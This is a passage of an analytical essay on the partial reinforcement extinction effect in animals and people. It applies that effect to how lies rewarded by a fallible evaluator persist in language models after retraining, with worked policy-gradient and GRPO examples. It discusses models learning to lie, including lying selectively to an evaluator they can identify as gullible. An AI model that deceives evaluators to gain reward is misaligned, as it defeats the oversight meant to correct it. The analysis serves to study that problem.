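Rats may well remember for that long. Capaldi and Spivey (1964) gave rats one run a day, with food every second day, and the rats came to run faster on days when food was due. Their only clue was what had happened 24 hours earlier. Some researchers could not repeat the result. Mellgren and his colleagues later did, and found that it depended on how easily the rats could retrieve the memory. In one failed attempt, for instance, the start box looked different from the goal box, which made it a weaker reminder of the last time the rat had found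 the goal box empty.

Because of these overnight memories, reversing a day's runs does not test the theory cleanly. Several experimenters instead varied the reward that followed the empty box. One group of rats got a repeating sequence of a small reward, nothing and a large reward. Another got a large reward, nothing and a small reward. Both groups received the same amount of food and the same number of empty boxes. The rats that found a large reward after the empty box kept running longer in extinction, as Capaldi predicted, since a larger reward should make the memory of the empty box a stronger cue. According to Capaldi, frustration theory seems unable to explain the difference. A discrimination account based only on how often the rats found food or how much they found cannot explain it either.

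Capaldi, Hart and Stanley (1963) tried to break the link between the empty box and the next reward. Between an unrewarded run and the next rewarded one, they put the rat directly into a goal box that contained food. The rat had not run for this food, but it would start its next run remembering food instead of an empty box. These rats extinguished faster than several control groups, even though only some of their runs had been rewarded.

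A second experiment makes it less likely that the extra meals had some other effect. Capaldi and Spivey (1963) gave the extra food in a box that was lighter or darker than the runway's goal box, and this time the rats remained persistent. Capaldi's explanation is that the different box left the memory of the empty goal box intact, and the runway brought that memory back on the next run.

Capaldi also assumed that rats remember roughly how many unrewarded runs they have had in a row. Fifteen unrewarded runs in extinction should seem more like three than like one, so a rat that has found food after three should keep going for longer than a rat that has found it only after one. Schedules that reward fewer runs usually contain longer unrewarded stretches, which would explain why they usually produce more persistence. Bacon (1962) trained rats with food on 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of their runs,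 for between 10 and 300 runs. Persistence increased as the percentage fell and as training got longer.

Experiments can vary the percentage of rewarded runs separately from the length of the unrewarded stretches. In some, the schedule with the higher percentage also had the longer stretches, and it produced more persistence. Persistence in those cases depended on the arrangement of the missing rewards rather than their number. If this held for lies in training, a lie that failed five times in a row and then worked could be more persistent than one that failed every other time, even if the first lie worked more often overall.

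Sequential theory also explains why, after only a little training, rats on strict alternation keep running longer in extinction than rats rewarded irregularly on half the trials. This result seems at first to contradict the experiment by Tyler and colleagues, but the order reverses after more training. On the alternating schedule, every reward after an empty box strengthens the same cue, the memory of one empty box, so that cue becomes strong quickly. The irregular schedule divides its rewards among memories of one, two and three empty boxes. These take longer to become strong but prepare the rat better for the long stretches of empty boxes in extinction.

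### One animal, two signals and the same memory

The result that is hardest for both Amsel and Capaldi to explain comes from experiments in which one animal learns under both schedules. *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) describes a pigeon experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1999. He used one signal for continuous reinforcement and another for partial reinforcement, and mixed the two kinds of trial within a session. When the rewards stopped, the pigeons kept responding longer to the partially reinforced signal.

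If the memory of an unrewarded trial is a cue to respond, it should have helped the birds respond to both signals. It might even have helped more with the continuously reinforced signal, because food always followed that signal, even after a trial without food. The same argument applies to frustration left over from the previous trial. Other researchers have since found the effect within individual rats, although earlier experiments by Pavlik and Carlton and by Nevin had produced the opposite result. The designs differ too much for any of these results to settle the matter, but neither a general memory of missing food nor general frustration can easily explain a PREE when it does appear within one animal.

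Seitz and colleagues proposed that rewarded responses strengthen an animal's tendency to respond, while unrewarded responses strengthen a separate tendency to hold back. Each tendency grows quickly at first and more slowly as it nears its limit. After partial reinforcement, the tendency to hold back is already well developed, so each unrewarded response in extinction changes the animal's behaviour only a little. After continuous reinforcement, that tendency starts from zero and grows fastest at the beginning of extinction.

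The proposal implies that the animal has to respond in vain during training. Seitz and colleagues tested this with pigeons that pecked a key on a screen for food while coloured rectangles served as signals. Two of the colours brought food on a quarter of trials. For one of these, the researchers removed the key on every unrewarded trial, so the birds saw the colour but could not peck. The birds showed a PREE only for the other colour. Amsel and Capaldi would both have predicted a PREE for both colours, because the birds had missed food under each.

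Removing the key also signaled to the birds that no food was coming, and when the key was present, pecking always brought food. This made the intermittency cued rather than random, and the birds may have extinguished quickly because they were in effect on a continuous schedule whenever they could peck. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in their mathematical model. It predicts that, with enough training, an animal on a partial schedule will stop responding while rewards are still coming, which animals do not seem to do.

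### Counting the rewards that fail to arrive

In 2000, Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon suggested that an animal estimates how often rewards come and stops when too many expected rewards have failed to arrive. On this account, partial reinforcement doesn't have to teach persistence.

If an animal stops after missing *M* expected rewards, and each trial in training brought a reward with probability *p*, the number of trials before it stops is

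*N* = *M* / *p*.

If animals stop after missing 20 expected rewards, one that found food on every trial stops after 20 unrewarded trials. One that found food half the time stops after 40, and one that found it a tenth of the time stops after 200.

Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, presents extinction as a problem of inference. An animal cannot know how long a source of food will last, so evolution should have favoured brains that detect changes in it efficiently. In this account, the animal keeps a record of how often food has come, and its behaviour changes because recent experience no longer fits that record, not because each missing reward has slightly weakened a habit.

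A single threshold for the number of missed rewards fits the data from Gibbon and colleagues' pigeons, but not from Shull and Grimes's rats, which kept responding through more missed rewards after rich schedules than after lean ones.

Theories also differ on what the animal counts. Gallistel and Gibbon thought in terms of time, with the animal comparing how long a signal has been on without food with how long it used to be on for each reward. Capaldi thought in terms of trials. The two measures usually change together, because halving the share of rewarded trials also halves the food per second of signal.

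Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, separated the effects of trials and time by changing how long the signal lasted. In classical conditioning with food, some rats got a 10-second signal with food on a third of its presentations, while others got a 30-second signal with food every time. Both groups got food once per 30 seconds of signal on average, so if the rats tracked only time, their responding should have extinguished equally fast. They also compared a 10-second signal rewarded a fifth of the time with a 50-second signal rewarded every time, and a 10-second signal rewarded a third of the time with a 20-second signal rewarded two thirds of the time. In all four experiments, responding took longer to extinguish when a smaller share of trials had brought food.

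The rats rewarded on 33 per cent of trials took about three times as many trials as continuously reinforced rats before their responding began to decline, and those rewarded on 20 per cent took five times as many. These are the ratios that *N* = *M*/*p* gives if the animal counts in trials. They describe the delay before the decline starts, not its steepness.

The abstract of Chan's thesis states the relation backwards. It describes the number of trials to extinction as "directly proportional" to the share of trials rewarded. Taken literally, this would mean that continuously reinforced rats lasted longest, which is the opposite of the PREE that Chan set out to explain. In the 2019 paper's figures, fewer rewarded trials in training mean more trials to extinction.

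Chan also varied the extinction phase. Giving partially reinforced rats more trials without food eliminated the PREE, but making the trials longer without adding more did not. This again suggests that rats keep track of trials more than of time. In another experiment, Chan made food much rarer than in training instead of stopping it completely, and the PREE still appeared. Chan concluded that the rats had learned both what to expect from each trial and how long food usually took to arrive. Making food rarer is closer than full extinction to the case of an improved evaluator who still misses some lies.

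Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019) argued in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* that the PREE depends on the unrewarded trials themselves. They first compared a signal that always brought one food pellet with a signal that always brought two. If the PREE depended on the rate of food, responding to the two-pellet signal should have extinguished faster, but they found no reliable difference. In the same experiments, a signal that brought food half the time produced the usual PREE. This comparison alone doesn't rule out every kind of counting, because an animal that counted meals instead of pellets would behave in the same way.

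Their other experiments are harder to explain by counting. The rats received one signal, A, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second signal, X. When A alone always brought food and the combination did so only some of the time, responding to the combination took longer to extinguish. When the researchers reversed the schedules, responding to A alone and responding to the combination extinguished at about the same rate.

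If the rats had kept a separate reward rate for each situation, their response to the combination should have extinguished faster in the second arrangement, because there the combination had always brought food. Harris and colleagues concluded that the rats had attached what they learned from unrewarded trials to particular signals. In the second arrangement they attached it to A, which was also part of the combination, so the extra persistence carried over. In the first arrangement they could attach it to X, which was absent when A appeared alone.

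If deception worked similarly, a lie that had often failed in one setting could become persistent in another that shared some of its features, even if it had never failed there. A developer would then need more than the lie's success rate in each setting to predict how long it would last.

The results from rats may not hold even for other rodents. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, also matched the rate of food while varying the share of rewarded trials, but in mice, and found no difference in extinction. The mice had learned something about the share of rewarded trials, since they checked the food tray more just after the end of a signal that had always brought food. But their responding during the signal seemed to depend on the rate of food over time, as Gallistel and Gibbon would predict. Sanderson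 and colleagues note that other researchers have found a PREE in mice, including in runways, when they did not match the rate of food, so mice probably can show the effect.

### What a learner would need

None of these explanations covers all the animal results, and more than one process may operate in the same rat. The explanations also require different abilities, which affects whether a neural network could show a PREE for the same reasons.

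Capaldi's theory requires the learner to have access to its recent outcomes when it next acts. Language models in training often don't. A model that answers a question and receives a score usually gets the next question without any record of that score. The score has changed its weights, but the model can't recall that its last lie failed, so reward cannot turn that memory into a cue. A model does have this information when it makes several attempts in one session and sees the result of each. A coding model that tries a trick, reads that the tests failed, tries again and passes has gone through the same sequence of failure and reward that made Capaldi's rats persistent.

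Amsel's theory requires the learner to expect a reward and to react emotionally when it does not come. The reaction must also last, or return, so that it is present on a later rewarded attempt. In policy-gradient training, the closest equivalent to disappointment is a negative advantage, which the algorithm calculates only after the model has produced its output. The model cannot learn to keep acting despite this signal unless some information about it reaches the model before its next output.

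Gallistel and Gibbon's account of stopping requires a learner to have a stored estimate of the usual reward rate, a running count of missing rewards and a rule for when to stop. A baseline can serve as a crude estimate of the reward rate, but ordinary policy-gradient methods have no stopping rule, and their small updates are closer to the gradual weakening that Gallistel rejects. The discrimination account requires only that the learner can detect some difference between training and extinction and behave differently because of it. A network that never receives its rewards as input could meet that requirement if the new evaluator's prompts looked different from the old one's.

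The proposal by Seitz and colleagues assumes only that each additional unrewarded attempt changes the learner less than the one before, so the learner doesn't need emotion or memory of the last trial. Calculating the size of policy-gradient updates at different points in learning would show whether this kind of training has that property.

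## People choosing between buttons: weaker in training, slightly stronger afterwards

Studies of people at work have mostly failed to support the advice that psychology textbooks often draw from the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), which is to make a good habit last by rewarding it only some of the time. In the 1970s, for example, tree planters on a partial bonus schedule were less productive than planters who got the bonus every time. In some field studies, partial schedules did worse even when they paid more on average. But the field evidence is thin. In *Schedules of Monetary Reinforcement in Organizational Behavior Management*, Dickinson and Poling (1996) re-examined a 1992 review of ways to schedule incentive pay, which covered eight articles, the latest from 1982.

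Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, suggested that the two kinds of study disagree because laboratory researchers mostly look at what happens after the reward stops, while field researchers look at performance as a whole. Nevin had already proposed something similar. Hochman and Erev tested the idea by measuring the same people during training and after the rewards stopped.

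### Nine points every time, or seventeen half the time

In the first experiment, 24 students at the Technion in Israel chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times. One button, which Hochman and Erev called the demoted option, always gave 8 points. The other was the promoted option, the one the rewards were meant to encourage. During the first 100 trials, it gave an average of 9 points. It gave 11 students exactly 9 points every time, and gave the other 13 students 17 points on half the trials and 1 point on the rest. During the second 100 trials, the extinction phase, it gave everyone 1 point.

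Nobody told the students what the buttons paid or that the payoffs would change. After each choice, the screen showed what the chosen button had paid and what the other one would have paid. The session took about ten minutes, and each student earned a few dollars.

Hochman and Erev gave the groups the same number of trials and the same average payoff by making the occasional reward nearly twice as large. This made an unrewarded trial different from a rat's empty goal box, because a student who got 1 point could see that the other button would have given 8.

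During training, students on the continuous schedule chose the promoted button on 92 per cent of trials and students on the partial schedule on 68 per cent. In extinction the order reversed, with 3 per cent for the continuous group and 6 per cent for the partial group. Hilton considered this crossing pattern the best evidence for a PREE. But the partial group's lead of about 3 percentage points in extinction was much smaller than its deficit of about 24 points in training. Over the whole session, the continuous group chose the button 48 per cent of the time and the partial group 36 per cent.

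One could truthfully report that partial reward doubled persistence. One could also report that both groups gave up almost at once.

### Choosing by resemblance to the past

Hochman and Erev explained the results with a hypothesis called contingent sampling. It holds that people facing a choice recall similar past occasions and pick whatever paid best then, ignoring the rest of their experience even when it would give a better estimate.

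In the version of the hypothesis that Hochman and Erev tested, two occasions resemble each other if the same short sequence of outcomes came just before them. An outcome is a gain (G) if the promoted button paid more than its rival and a loss (L) if it paid less. The recent run of outcomes is a cue, as in Capaldi's sequential account of rats in a runway, but here the person uses the cue to recall past payoffs.

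Suppose a person predicts the next payoff by averaging the payoffs from earlier trials that followed the same two outcomes, and the first nine trials on the partial schedule were L, L, L, G, L, L, G, L, L. The tenth choice comes after two losses, as did the third, fourth and seventh trials. The third paid 1 point, and the fourth and seventh paid 17 each, for an average of about 11.7. The other button pays 8 points, so the person chooses the promoted button, although it has lost on seven of nine trials.

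Hochman and Erev ran computer simulations of people who followed this rule, using sequences of one to five outcomes. The main pattern appeared at every length, and a length of four fitted the students' choices best. There are 16 possible sequences of four gains and losses, so even after 100 training trials, a simulated person on the partial schedule has only about six memories of each.

Six memories can easily lead to the wrong choice. If three of the six were wins, they average 9 points and the promoted button looks better, but if only two were wins, they average 6.33 and it looks worse. The chance of at least three wins in six is 42/64, or about 66 per cent, which is close to the students' rate of 68 per cent. (Earlier in training there are fewer memories, so the simulated rate varies.) On the continuous schedule every memory is of 9 points, so one is enough to choose correctly.

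The same rule produces the small reversal in extinction. A simulated person from the continuous schedule begins extinction after four gains, remembers only receiving 9 points, and chooses the promoted button, which now gives 1. The next four choices are random because they follow sequences that never occurred in training, such as three gains and a loss. By the sixth trial, the simulated person has one memory of what follows four losses, a bad one, and switches permanently. The simulated person therefore chooses the promoted button once on the first trial and twice on average in the four random choices. That makes an average of three choices in 100, the same as for the real students.

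Someone from the partial schedule has already had about six runs of four losses, and some of those runs were followed by a trial that paid 17. Remembering those trials can lead them to choose the promoted button for a little longer. In the model, they persist because a run of losses is familiar and has sometimes ended well, not because partial reward has strengthened a habit.

The good fit does not prove that people keep track of four outcomes. A competing model, smooth fictitious play, fit the first experiment slightly better, though it had two adjustable numbers and contingent sampling had only one. It assumes that a person keeps one running estimate of what each button pays and tends to choose the button with the higher estimate. The two models predicted different results if the other button paid less.

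### A worse alternative

The second experiment kept the promoted button's payoffs the same and lowered the alternative's from 8 points to 5 for some students and to 2 for others. It had 49 students in four groups of 12 or 13. Contingent sampling predicted that partial reward would reduce the promoted button's total share of choices when the alternative paid 5 and increase it when the alternative paid 2. Fictitious play predicted little difference between the schedules in either case.

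The students behaved as contingent sampling predicted. The table shows the share of all 200 choices that went to the promoted button, with the first experiment in the top row.

| Payoff of the other button | Continuous schedule | Partial schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 48% | 36% | −12 points |
| 5 points | 50% | 34% | −16 points |
| 2 points | 51% | 58% | +7 points |

In the bottom row, students on the partial schedule chose the promoted button about 116 times in 200 trials. Training lasted 100 trials, so even if they chose it every time during training, about 16 choices must have come after it dropped to 1 point. In the first experiment, the partial group made about 6 such choices. Partial reward also slowed both learning and extinction in the second experiment. When the alternative was poor, it reduced choices of the promoted button less during training and increased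 them more during extinction.

Contingent sampling explains both changes. In training, a simulated person with six memories prefers the promoted button to 8 points if at least three of those memories are wins, which has a 66 per cent chance. Two wins are enough when the alternative is 5 points (89 per cent), and one is enough when it is 2 points (98 per cent). Irregular reward therefore hardly weakens the behaviour when the alternative is poor enough.

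The effect on extinction is larger. Take a simulated person who remembers six occasions after four losses, three of them wins, for a total of 54 points. Each further trial in extinction adds a memory worth 1 point, so after *j* of them the average is

(54 + *j*) / (6 + *j*).

The person keeps choosing the promoted button while this average is higher than what the other button gives. If the other button gives 8 points, that lasts for one trial, because the next average is 55/7, or about 7.9. It lasts for six trials if the other button gives 5 points, and for 42 if it gives 2, even though the history of reward is identical in all three cases. A simulated person from the continuous schedule is expected to choose the promoted button three times in every case.

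Persisting also lost people far fewer points when the alternative was poor. Each choice of the promoted button in extinction lost them 1 point when the other button gave 2, compared with 7 points when it gave 8. People may take less care to avoid a small loss, whatever they remember.

The abstract states that the overall effect of partial reward varies inversely with the attractiveness of the alternative. This holds within the second experiment but not consistently across all three values, because partial reward did more damage when the alternative paid 5 than when it paid 8. With about a dozen people in each group and two separate experiments, that difference could easily be due to chance. The change from a negative to a positive effect is better supported.

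### Strength, persistence and the total

In these experiments, partial reward made people choose the promoted button less often in training but more often in extinction. Either schedule can produce more choices of that button across both phases combined, depending partly on how long each phase lasts. In the first experiment, more training would have increased the continuous group's lead in total choices, while more extinction would have changed little because both groups had nearly stopped choosing the button.

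Real rewards often stop and start more than once, so Hochman and Erev repeated the study with a 5 per cent chance of a switch after every trial, which made each phase last about 20 trials on average. Partial reward still lowered the total when the alternative paid 8 or 5 and raised it when the alternative paid 2. They give the example of a factory where workers should test every unit, but the supervisor is only sometimes there to reward testing. Rewarding some of the tests she sees can work well if the test is quick, but she should reward all of them if it is demanding enough that workers are tempted to skip it.

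With deception, the promoted button corresponds to the lie and the demoted button to the honest answer. The reward for honesty affects how common a lie becomes in training, and these results suggest that it also affects how long the lie lasts afterwards. A lie that used to work half the time should fade quickly if honesty earns nearly as much, and slowly if honesty earns almost nothing. An evaluator's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how long a lie will last.

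Someone counting every lie told during a project would care about the total, which partial reward lowered in two of the three conditions. But for deciding whether to release a model after fixing its evaluator, only the lying that remains would matter. Partial reward was worse by that measure, though by only 3 choices in 100 in the first experiment.

### What the other button would have paid

The students could see the promoted button's payoffs without choosing it. Even those who had already switched could see its payoff drop to 1 point, and everyone would have seen any recovery. A language model in training doesn't get this information, because it gets no score for a lie it doesn't tell.

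*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that rare bad outcomes affected people's later choices differently depending on whether they saw both payoffs or only the payoff of the option they chose (partial feedback). One reason is the hot stove effect, in which a person avoids an option after a bad experience and so never finds out that it has improved.

The same analysis found that people were relatively likely to repeat a risky choice just after it had produced a rare good outcome. On the following trial they were least likely to take the risk, and then they became more likely to take it for about 15 trials before the rate declined. If something similar happened in extinction, people used to rare rewards might try harder during the first part of a losing run. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* suggests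 that people might behave this way because they look for regularities in their surroundings and so rely on a few selected experiences.

The instruction to earn as much as possible also made the button task an explicit decision. A student who noticed the change could drop the promoted button on purpose, and ten minutes of practice for a few dollars probably wouldn't create a habit strong enough to prevent that. Gambling is a more familiar case of people persisting against their interests. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* found that in a simulated slot-machine game, both how often people had won and the time between plays affected how long they continued once they could no longer win.

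### Two colours, one correct answer

Hochman and Erev gave each student one schedule. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Frode Svartdal gave some participants two. Participants saw a colour on a screen, followed by a sequence of two button presses, and had to respond with the opposite sequence. The colour signalled how often a correct answer would earn the reward, which was a message that the answer was correct. Participants who had only one schedule showed the usual PREE, but those who alternated between two showed the reverse, persisting longer under the colour that had brought more frequent reward.

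Kruse and Overmier had used a similar design with rats and found an ordinary PREE within the same animals. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the rats had to press a different lever after each sound, while Svartdal's participants had to follow the same rule under both colours. In their simulated neural circuit, the expectation of missing a reward could itself become a cue for action. With two levers, that expectation became linked to the lever on the partial schedule and favoured it when all rewards stopped. When the same response was correct for both signals, the expectation gave the partial schedule no such advantage, and the simulation reproduced Svartdal's reversal.

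Lowe and colleagues built the simulation to account for two known results, one from rats and one from people, so their explanation still needs to be tested in a new experiment that changes only the number of correct responses. If the explanation held for language models, a lie that had fooled one evaluator half the time might outlast a lie that had always fooled another, but only if fooling each evaluator required a different lie.

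## A two-choice learner worked out by hand

The main explanations of the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) require a learner that remembers its last outcome, feels disappointed or counts missing rewards. The effect might also follow from ordinary learning from reward, without any of these abilities. Two standard learning rules are simple enough to check by hand, one from psychology and one that underlies the policy-gradient methods used to train language models. Numbers without a named source come from worked examples, not experiments.

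### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a model of classical conditioning in which an animal learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. With a single signal, the rule is

*V* ← *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

where *V* is how strongly the animal expects a reward after the signal, *r* is 1 on rewarded trials and 0 on unrewarded ones, and *a* is the learning rate. If *a* is 0.1, each trial moves the expectation a tenth of the way towards what just happened.

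After long continuous training, *V* is close to 1. After long training with reward on a random half of the trials, it fluctuates around 0.5. In extinction, *V* loses a tenth of its remaining value on every trial, so after *n* trials it is 0.9^*n* times its starting value.

Suppose the animal stops responding once *V* falls below 0.05. It stops after 29 unrewarded trials if *V* starts at 1, and after 22 if *V* starts at 0.5. An animal rewarded on one trial in ten would start at about 0.1 and stop after 7. This is the reverse of the PREE, and Seitz and colleagues give the Rescorla-Wagner model as an example of a theory that the effect challenges.

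A lucky run of rewards just before extinction can't make the partially rewarded animal persist longer than the continuously rewarded one, because *V* never rises above 1. Giving rewards a higher learning rate than omissions doesn't do so either. With a rate of 0.1 for rewards and 0.02 for omissions, rewarding half the trials brings *V* to about 0.83 instead of 0.5. The animal then stops after 140 unrewarded trials, compared with 149 after continuous training, so the gap is narrower but still in the wrong direction.

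The animal carries only one number, *V*, into extinction. Two animals with the same *V* will behave identically from then on, however they reached it, and an animal with a lower *V* will stay below one with a higher *V*. Extinction curves therefore can't cross, or start together and then separate, which are the two patterns Hilton considered the best evidence for a PREE. Seitz and colleagues avoid this problem by using two numbers, one for the tendency to respond and one for the tendency to hold back.

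### A policy that lies with probability *p*

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes an expectation. A policy-gradient method changes the probability of an action directly, and the two can behave quite differently.

Take a model that answers the same question over and over. Each time it either lies, with probability *p*, or answers honestly. A single adjustable weight, *x*, sets the probability through the sigmoid function:

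*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The model lies half the time when *x* is 0, 88 per cent of the time when *x* is 2, and 12 per cent of the time when *x* is −2. *p* never quite reaches 1, however large *x* becomes.

Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives the standard update for a learner that chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. For this model, with step size *s*, reward *R* and baseline *b*, the update is:

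- after a lie, *x* changes by *s*(*R* − *b*)(1 − *p*);
- after an honest answer, *x* changes by −*s*(*R* − *b*)*p*.

(Walton gives each option its own weight. With two options that doubles the speed of learning but makes no other difference here.)

The average change follows from weighting each case by how often it occurs. If lies earn *L* on average and honest answers earn *H*, it is

*p* × *s*(*L* − *b*)(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *s*(*H* − *b*)*p* = *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*L* − *H*).

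The baseline cancels because it is the same for both actions. Only the gap between the two average rewards remains, multiplied by the step size and by *p*(1 − *p*). This last factor is largest when the model lies half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never lies.

This result contradicts the idea that frequent failures must leave a lie weak. Suppose *p* is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, honesty never pays and a lie pays 1 one time in ten. With a baseline of 0.1, a successful lie raises *x* by 0.045 and a failed one lowers it by 0.005. But an honest answer also fails to earn anything, and each one raises *x* by 0.005. Successful lies make up 5 per cent of answers, failed lies 45 per cent and honest answers 50 per cent, so the average change is

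0.05 × 0.045 − 0.45 × 0.005 + 0.50 × 0.005 = 0.0025.

Without a baseline, only successful lies change *x*, and each raises it by 0.05. They make up 5 per cent of answers, so the average change per answer is again 0.0025. The baseline makes individual updates less erratic but doesn't reduce the average increase in *x* when lies rarely succeed.

A similar difference appears in the Rescorla-Wagner model if the surroundings count as a second signal. Cesarano (2026) notes in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* that, under some conditions, the strength of a response then settles at the probability of reward with the response minus the probability without it. With rewards of 0 or 1, this difference equals *L* − *H*.

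The policy's expected path depends only on average rewards. Nine points every time therefore has the same expected effect as an even chance of 17 points or 1, although the students in Hochman and Erev's experiment responded to them very differently. If the steps are small, the order of rewarded and unrewarded attempts, which Capaldi found important in rats, has no systematic effect either. Luck still makes individual training runs differ, especially when a few large rewards produce most of the learning.

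### Learning the lie and unlearning it

When the steps are small, calculus turns the average update into a formula for the whole course of training. A model that starts by lying half the time and trains for *t* steps reaches the value of *x* that satisfies

2 sinh(*x*) + 2*x* = *s* × (*L* − *H*) × *t*

where sinh(*x*), the hyperbolic sine, is half the difference between e^*x* and e^(−*x*). The right-hand side is the step size times the gap in reward times the number of steps.

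In the table, the step size is 0.1 and honesty gets no reward during training. The evaluator then improves, so honesty always gets a reward of 1 and lying gets none. The last two columns show how many steps it takes for lying to fall to 50 per cent and then 5 per cent of answers.

| How often the lie paid | Training steps | Lies at the end of training | Steps until 50% lies | Steps until 5% lies |
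|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 98.9% | 1,000 | 1,248 |
| Half the time | 1,000 | 97.7% | 500 | 748 |
| One time in ten | 1,000 | 87% | 100 | 348 |
| One time in ten | 10,000 | 98.9% | 1,000 | 1,248 |

After equal numbers of steps, the lie that was always rewarded is both stronger and harder to remove, which is again the reverse of the PREE. But the two lies differ much less in frequency than in persistence. The lie rewarded one time in ten appears in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 98.9 per cent for the other, yet retraining brings it down to half in a tenth of the time. When *p* is near 1, a small difference in *p* corresponds to a large difference in *x*. A test that measured only how often the lies appear at the end of training would therefore miss most of the difference in how long they take to remove.

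The last row shows that ten times as much training at a tenth of the payoff rate produces exactly the same policy, because the expected number of rewards is the same. Learning in this model depends on the number of rewards, much as it did in Gibbon and colleagues' pigeons. Extinction in the model also depends on that number, but in Humphreys's experiment, the group that received air puffs on half the trials kept responding longer than a continuous group that received the same number of puffs.

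The table also shows how the policy differs from the Rescorla-Wagner expectation. An expectation trained with reward one time in ten settles near 0.1. The policy keeps moving towards always lying as long as lies earn more reward than honesty, so a low reward rate only slows it down. A model that initially lies in 1 per cent of its answers needs 1,082 steps to reach 50 per cent if every lie is rewarded, and 10,818 if one in ten is.

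The same slow stretch appears at the end of extinction. From one half, the share of lies takes 248 steps to fall to 5 per cent, 1,082 to fall to 1 per cent and about 10,100 to fall to one in a thousand. Each tenfold reduction eventually takes about ten times as long, because a model that rarely lies gives the evaluator few lies to mark down. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for any number of options, with the remaining shortfall in reward shrinking in proportion to 1/*t*. A Rescorla-Wagner expectation falls by the same percentage on every trial, so each tenfold reduction takes the same number of trials.

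If lies are rewarded again, how quickly the model relearns to lie depends only on how often it was still lying when retraining stopped. A model retrained until it lies 5 per cent of the time returns to 50 per cent in 248 steps if every lie is then rewarded. If retraining had continued down to 1 per cent, the return would take 1,082 steps, as long as for a model that had never lied more than 1 per cent of the time. Animals usually relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, but this learner retains nothing from its first training except the current value of *x*.

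It also matters whether the model can predict when a lie will be rewarded. Suppose that every tenth question goes to an evaluator who believes and rewards every lie, the other evaluators reward nothing, and the model can tell them apart. It then learns one weight for the gullible evaluator and another for everyone else. After 1,000 questions it has answered only 100 of hers, but every lie to her has been rewarded, so it lies to her 87 per cent of the time. It still lies to the others half the time. If she then starts rewarding honesty instead, the model needs another 100 of her questions, and so 1,000 questions in total, before it lies to her only half the time. When the same number of rewards came at random, 100 questions were enough. Intermittent rewards that the model can predict therefore make this lie less widespread but slower to remove, because the questions that could correct it are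 rare.

### When nothing pays any more

In most animal experiments, extinction means that the food stops and nothing replaces it. The Rescorla-Wagner expectation then falls, but the policy's rate of lying doesn't, because the gap in reward between lying and honesty is 0. A model that lied 98.9 per cent of the time when rewards ended will continue to do so, however long training lasts. A baseline left over from the earlier training may make *x* wander, but it doesn't make *x* fall on average.

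The speed of unlearning depends on how much more reward honesty earns than lying. If honesty earns 0.2 and lying earns 0, the 1,000 and 100 steps in the table become 5,000 and 500. If honesty earns 0.5 but the improved evaluator still misses one lie in ten, lying earns 0.1 on average. The gap is then 0.4, and the steps become 2,500 and 250. Hochman and Erev's students likewise persisted longer when the alternative was poor.

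Not every learning rule that uses a baseline has this property. Cesarano describes an actor-critic method, which stores an expected reward for each situation (the critic) and a separate preference for each response (the actor). After each response, the rule changes only the preference for the response just made, in proportion to the reward minus the expectation. When rewards stop, each response earns less than expected, so the preference for it falls. The model lies more often than it tells the truth, so the preference for lying falls more often, and the model drifts back towards lying half the time.

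This rule can even produce a PREE. Suppose two such models both lie in 90 per cent of their answers, and honesty was never rewarded. The first model's lies were always rewarded, so its expected reward is 0.9 per answer. The second model's lies were rewarded one time in ten, so its expected reward is 0.09, and it needed more training to reach the same share of lies. With learning rates of 0.1 for both expectations and preferences, the first model's share of lies falls to about 82 per cent after all rewards stop, and the second's to about 89. Both shares then level off because expected reward has fallen to about zero, so unrewarded answers barely change the preferences.

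The stored expectation is a second number that differs between the models even when their behaviour is the same, so their curves can separate. In the policy-gradient update, the same disappointment cancels out because honest answers are rarer than lies but each one moves *x* further, in the opposite direction.

### What GRPO changes

The policy-gradient update above leaves out a step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). After subtracting the group's average reward, the original version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

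If an evaluator approves one answer out of eight, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The approved answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven others gets −0.38. If the evaluator approves four out of eight, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a rare success strengthens its answer more than twice as much as a common one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how dividing by the standard deviation affects the update from a whole group, using the same kind of one-weight policy. Suppose the evaluator rewards all the lies and nothing else, and let *m* be the share of the group's answers that are rewarded. The update is then proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)) with the division and to *m*(1 − *m*) without it. With the division, one rewarded answer in eight produces an update 66 per cent as large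 as four in eight would. Without it, the figure is only 44 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the relative effect of rare rewards.

The calculation changes slightly if lies only sometimes pay, because the failed lies are then among the unrewarded answers. In large groups, the average GRPO update is

*s* × (1 − *p*) × √(*m* / (1 − *m*)).

If a model lies half the time and every lie is rewarded, *m* is 0.5 and the update is 0.5 times the step size. If only one lie in ten is rewarded, *m* is 0.05 and the update is about 0.115 times the step size. A tenfold difference in how often lies are rewarded produces only a 4.4-fold difference in the initial speed of learning.

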